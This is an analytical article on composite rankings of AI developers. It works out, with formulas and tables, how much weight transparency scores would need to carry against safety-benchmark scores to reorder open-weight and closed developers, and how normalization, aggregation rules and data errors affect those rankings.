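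### The weight at which two developers swap places

Suppose a ranking gives each developer a behavior score B and a transparency score T, both out of 100, and combines them like this:

S = (1 − w)B + wT

Here w is the weight on transparency, from 0 to 1. An open developer trails a closed one by b points on behavior and leads it by t points on transparency. In the combined score, the open developer loses (1 − w)b points and gains wt points, so it comes out ahead when wt is greater than (1 − w)b. Adding wb to both sides gives w(b + t) > b, and so the open developer overtakes when:

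w > b / (b + t)

IBM scored 95 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and Google scored 41, a lead of 54 points. If IBM trailed Google by 10 points on behavior, it would overtake Google at any transparency weight above 10/64, or about 0.16. For instance, if Google scored 91 on behavior and IBM scored 81, a transparency weight of 0.2 would give Google a combined score of 81.0 and IBM 83.8.

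DeepSeek scored 32 on the FMTI, nine points below Google. If it also scored lower on behavior, it would rank below Google however the two scores were weighted.

The next table applies the formula to the FMTI totals from Wan and colleagues. It shows how much weight transparency would need for each open developer to overtake each closed one, assuming the open developer trails by 10 points on behavior.

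| Closed developer | IBM | AI21 Labs | DeepSeek | Meta | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 30% | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Anthropic | 17% | 33% | Never | Never | Never |
| Google | 16% | 29% | Never | Never | Never |
| OpenAI | 14% | 24% | Never | Never | Never |
| xAI | 11% | 16% | 36% | 37% | 45% |

In the 40 pairings of an open developer with a closed one, a weight of 25% would put the open developer ahead in 11, all involving IBM or AI21 Labs. A weight of 50% would raise the number to 23, but no weight could reverse 16 of the pairings.

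Transparency and accountability are two of TrustLLM's eight dimensions, so 25% is a natural combined weight to try. If a ranking weighted all eight equally and IBM led Google by 54 points on each of these two, IBM's total lead of 108 points would offset an average deficit of up to 18 points on each of the other six.

That calculation favors IBM, because its 54-point lead is on the FMTI as a whole. IBM and Google both have full marks on the FMTI's three accountability indicators. With a 54-point lead on transparency and none on accountability, IBM could offset an average deficit of no more than nine points.

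### Matched scores from mid-2025

The 10-point deficit is an assumption, and it is better to use real scores where they exist. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 report collected results from three behavioral benchmarks, HELM Safety, TrustLLM and AIR-Bench, at about the time the FMTI team chose its flagship models. AIR-Bench has 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies, and its score is the percentage of requests that a model appropriately refuses.

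Six developers have scores on all three benchmarks and on the FMTI. The table converts every score to a 100-point scale.

| Developer | Flagship | Weights | FMTI | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 | 98 | 85 | 61 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 46 | 97 | 82 | 64 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 | 91 | 74 | 62 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 | 91 | 69 | 60 |
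| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 32 | 87 | 53 | 62 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 | 86 | 51 | 61 |

The versions match well, with one exception. Anthropic's AIR-Bench score is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than the one the FMTI covers.

Combining HELM Safety with the FMTI gives these ranks:

| Developer | Behavior only | 25% transparency | 50% | 75% | Transparency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
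| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 3= | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta (open) | 3= | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek (open) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| xAI | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

No open developer overtakes a closed one, whatever weight transparency is given. Meta and DeepSeek already beat xAI on behavior, and they trail the other three closed developers on transparency. The only change in the order between open and closed developers is that Google, which is tied with Meta on behavior, moves ahead of it. Among the closed developers, Anthropic overtakes OpenAI once transparency has a weight of about 8%.

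AIR-Bench gives the same result. On TrustLLM, the behavior scores are so close that even a small weight on transparency can change the ranking. Meta trails xAI by one point on behavior but leads by 17 on transparency, so it overtakes xAI when transparency has a weight of about 6%. This is the only case in the three benchmarks where adding transparency lifts an open developer past a closed one. OpenAI, a closed developer, starts one point behind DeepSeek, an open one, and overtakes it at a weight of 25%.

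Rounding makes that second figure unreliable. The Future of Life Institute's *TrustLLM Benchmark* (2025) also lists the six dimension scores, and averaging them puts DeepSeek 2.2 points ahead rather than one. OpenAI then needs a weight of about 42% to overtake DeepSeek. When both gaps are small, a one-point error can change the threshold substantially.

### Filling in TrustLLM's two empty dimensions

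These scores make it possible to roughly mark each developer on all eight dimensions, which TrustLLM does not do. The ranking below weights the dimensions equally. It uses the FMTI total for transparency and, for accountability, the share of the FMTI's three accountability indicators that each developer earned.

| Developer | Six behavioral dimensions | All eight dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 64 | 66.3 |
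| Google | 62 | 64.1 |
| OpenAI | 61 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek (open) | 62 | 54.7 |
| Meta (open) | 60 | 48.9 |
| xAI | 61 | 47.5 |

DeepSeek falls from joint second to fourth, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows from four points to nearly 19. Accountability causes most of the change, because the top three developers have full marks and the others have one point at most. Three yes-or-no questions now determine an eighth of the total, which is far too much weight for them, so a ranking that gives accountability its own dimension needs better evidence.

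### The missing case and a reversal in the other direction

IBM is the developer most likely to gain from a transparency weight, but the Future of Life Institute doesn't cover it. The nearest available figure is Granite 4.0 Small's 0.91 on HELM Safety, which would tie IBM with Gemini 2.5 and put it 0.07 behind o3. IBM would overtake Google at any transparency weight above zero and OpenAI at about 10%. However, the FMTI covers the older Granite 3.3, which might not score as well on safety.

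Alibaba's case is the reverse of IBM's. *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) gives November 2025 AIR-Bench scores of 79 for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B and 74 for Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Alibaba therefore leads by 5 points on behavior, but it trails Google by 15 points on the FMTI. Google overtakes Alibaba when transparency has more than 25% of the weight, or 5/(5 + 15), and at exactly 25% the two tie at 65.75. The models in the two sources don't match exactly, because AIR-Bench tested an updated version of Qwen 3.

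Replacing transparency with openness would change these results. Suppose T were 100 for a developer that releases its flagship's model weights and 0 for one that doesn't. DeepSeek trails Google by four points on HELM Safety, so it would overtake Google once T's weight exceeded 4/104, or about 4%. With the FMTI as T, DeepSeek would not overtake Google at any weight. A ranking that scores the release of model weights as "transparency" will therefore put different companies on top.

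More recent behavioral scores exist, but there is no 2026 FMTI. Combining the newer scores with the 2025 index would sometimes pair results for different models. For example, the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gives Alibaba 0.98 on HELM Safety for Qwen3.6 Max, a closed model, while Alibaba's FMTI score is for the open-weight Qwen 3. Meta would drop out of the ranking because its new flagship, Muse Spark, has no scores on these benchmarks.

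### Reweighting the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a comparison within 2026. The table combines the grade for "current harms", the domain closest to behavior, with the grades for governance and information sharing, all converted to numbers on the institute's scale. The institute's evidence also shows which companies released the weights of their leading models.

| Company | Leading model | Current harms | Governance and information sharing, averaged | All three domains |
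|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.7 | 3.15 | 3.00 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.0 | 2.35 | 2.23 |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.0 | 2.20 | 2.13 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Closed | 1.7 | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| Meta | Closed | 0.7 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | Open | 1.7 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| xAI | Closed | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Mistral | Open | 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Google DeepMind leads Z.ai by 0.3 on current harms. Averaging in the other two domains widens the lead to about 1.2, because Google DeepMind is 1.7 ahead on each. Across all nine companies, the closed group's average lead grows from 0.7 to 1.1.

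Only one pair of open and closed developers clearly changes order, with Meta (closed) overtaking Z.ai (open). Meta is a full grade behind Z.ai on current harms but 0.8 ahead on the average of the other two domains. It moves ahead overall once those two domains have more than about 56% of the weight, and they have 67% in an equally weighted average of all three.

The current harms grade measures more than how models behave. Only four of its nine indicators are collections of benchmarks. The rest cover watermarking, user privacy, military use, safety incidents and whether the company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. That last indicator counts against any developer that releases weights without protection against tampering, as Z.ai and DeepSeek did. Part of an open developer's lower grade can therefore come from releasing its weights rather than from its models'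 behavior.

On the benchmarks alone, Z.ai does better than Google. Its GLM 5.1 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.94 to 0.77 on AIR-Bench and by 0.58 to 0.57 on TrustLLM, and it also did better on the Center for AI Safety's tests. Gemini led only on HELM Safety, by 0.87 to 0.81. Google's small lead on current harms therefore probably comes from the indicators that aren't benchmarks.

Incidents can also outweigh test results. xAI got the same HELM Safety average as Google but failed the domain after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of minors. Failing xAI was a sensible judgment about harm, but it means the grade can't substitute for a safety test.

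### Rescaling the scores

A score's weight doesn't fully determine how much it affects a ranking. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers indices that rank countries, but its methods work equally well for companies. It treats normalization, which puts scores on a common scale, as a separate step before weighting and aggregation.

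HELM Safety and the FMTI both run from 0 to 100 here, but the six matched developers span 12 points on HELM Safety and 32 on the FMTI. At equal weights, transparency produces about 72% of the variation in their combined scores. Viet Duong Nguyen's *Sensitivity-based Weighting Method for Composite Indicators* proposes setting each score's weight to match the share of the variation it contributes. For these six developers, transparency would need a weight of only about 31% to contribute half of the variation.

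Min-max scaling, one of the methods in the handbook, rescales each set of scores so that the worst developer gets 0 and the best gets 100. If IBM is added to the six developers with its assumed HELM Safety score of 81, the behavior scores run from 81 to 98, and scaling turns IBM's 10-point deficit to Google into 59 points. IBM's transparency lead over Google grows only from 54 points to 67, so the weight on transparency that IBM needs to overtake Google rises from 16% to 47%.

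Both methods can distort the ranking. Raw scores give the FMTI the most influence because its scores vary more, and min-max scaling can turn a trivial difference in behavior into a huge difference in score. The risk of exaggeration is greatest when a benchmark no longer separates the leaders. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* marks HELM's version of that test as saturated, yet HarmBench accounts for nearly all of the 11-point gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek on HELM Safety.

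Min-max scaling also makes each comparison depend on who else is in the ranking. Among the six matched developers, Anthropic overtakes OpenAI at a weight of about 20% after scaling. Removing xAI from the ranking would lower that weight to 11%, although nothing about Anthropic or OpenAI would have changed. Fixed reference points, such as a minimum acceptable refusal rate, would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to justify them.

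### Rules that limit compensation

A weighted average lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. The table compares four alternatives that limit this. It uses HELM Safety scores of 91 for Google and 87 for DeepSeek, and the assumed 81 for IBM.

| Rule | When IBM overtakes Google | When DeepSeek overtakes Google |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of raw scores | Above 16% transparency | Never |
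| Weighted average after min-max scaling | Above 47% | Never |
| Geometric average | Above 12% | Never |
| Weighted vote | Above 50% | Never |
| Minimum behavior score of 85 | Never, because IBM fails | Never |
| Discount on Google's behavior score | Discount above 11% | Discount above 4% |

**Geometric averaging** multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so that S = B^(1 − w) × T^w. The ranking then depends on the ratio between the developers' scores. IBM's behavior score of 81 is 89% of Google's 91, while Google's transparency score of 41 is 43% of IBM's 95, so IBM overtakes Google at a lower w than with an ordinary average. People often recommend this method because it penalizes imbalance, but here it penalizes the closed developer for secrecy more than the open one for its behavior.

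Under geometric averaging, a single zero makes the total zero. If the Future of Life Institute combined its three grades this way, Z.ai's F for governance would lower its total from 0.90 to zero, level with DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral.

**Voting** ignores the size of each lead, so IBM's 54-point lead over Google would count as only one vote. The handbook covers several such methods as non-compensatory approaches. In a simple version, a developer gets one vote for each dimension on which it scores higher than its rival. On TrustLLM, DeepSeek beats Google on truthfulness, privacy and ethics, loses on safety and robustness, and ties on fairness, so it wins by three votes to two. Adding transparency and accountability gives Google two more votes, so Google wins by four to three.

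**Minimum thresholds** exclude any developer that scores too low on one measure, however well it scores on the others. A ranking that required 90 on HELM Safety and 40 on the FMTI would admit only Anthropic and Google from the matched six. Lowering the transparency minimum to 30 would also admit OpenAI and Meta, but DeepSeek would still miss the HELM Safety minimum. Meta would pass by only one point, so one disputed indicator could determine whether it qualified.

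**Discounting** reduces the credit for good behavior that outsiders can't verify. IBM would overtake Google if Google lost more than 11% of its behavior score and IBM lost nothing. The size of the discount should depend on the test. Researchers at Stanford ran HELM Safety themselves, so there is little reason to doubt Google's result at the time of the test. Developers' own tests deserve more suspicion, because Wan and colleagues found that IBM was the only one of 13 companies to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. If half of Google's 91 points came from private tests, it would take a 22% discount on that half for IBM to overtake.

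Discounting is the only rule in the table that could put DeepSeek ahead of Google. DeepSeek trails on both HELM Safety and the FMTI, so it stays behind under any method that never penalizes a higher score. But anyone who downloads R1 can repeat the test years later, and outsiders can't do this with Gemini. Taking more than 4% off Google's score for this reason would reverse the order. Whether that is fair depends on whether users need a result that can still be checked years later or only need to know how the service behaves now.

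### Gaps and errors in the data

Decisions about flawed data can affect a ranking as much as how its criteria are weighted. In the 2026 HELM Safety results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, a test of social bias. Its published average of 0.87 excludes that score. Including it would lower the average to 0.70 and drop Google from joint fourth to seventh of eight. BBQ accepts only exact matches to the right answer, so the zero may well mean that the model used the wrong format. Excluding the score is reasonable, but readers need to know that it was excluded.

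Google's 2026 AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is lower than all four scores it is supposed to summarize, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. Unless a score is missing, one of the figures is probably wrong.

DeepSeek R1's AIR-Bench average also fell from 0.53 in the summer of 2025 to 0.48 that November, although its results in the four risk areas barely changed. The November figure is a plain average of the four areas, but the earlier one apparently wasn't. A change of 0.05 is larger than many of the gaps that decide a ranking.

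### Reporting how much the weights matter

The simplest useful report gives the range of weights over which an order holds. For HELM Safety and the FMTI, the order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI at every transparency weight from 9% to 53%, so readers who favor a weight in that range don't need to settle on an exact number. A ranking published at only a single weight doesn't show how stable its order is.

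Each threshold also needs a margin of error. In the IBM example, a one-point error in the behavior gap moves the threshold by only 1.3 percentage points, because the transparency lead is so large. In the TrustLLM comparison between DeepSeek and OpenAI, a similar error moves the threshold by 17 percentage points.

Weights aren't the only choice to vary. The handbook makes uncertainty and sensitivity analysis a step of its own. An uncertainty analysis recalculates the ranking under many combinations of choices and reports how far each rank moves. A sensitivity analysis then works out which choice causes the movement. A small version for the matched developers uses three benchmarks and transparency weights of 10%, 25% and 40%, which makes nine rankings:

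| Developer | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 4 |
| Google | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (open) | 3 | 5 |
| Meta (open) | 4 | 5 |
| xAI | 6 | 6 |

The choice of benchmark matters more than the weight given to transparency. Changing that weight between 10% and 40% never moves any of the six companies by more than one place, but at a weight of 10%, switching from AIR-Bench to TrustLLM moves OpenAI from first to fourth. Adding IBM would make the weight matter much more, but someone would first have to test Granite 3.3.
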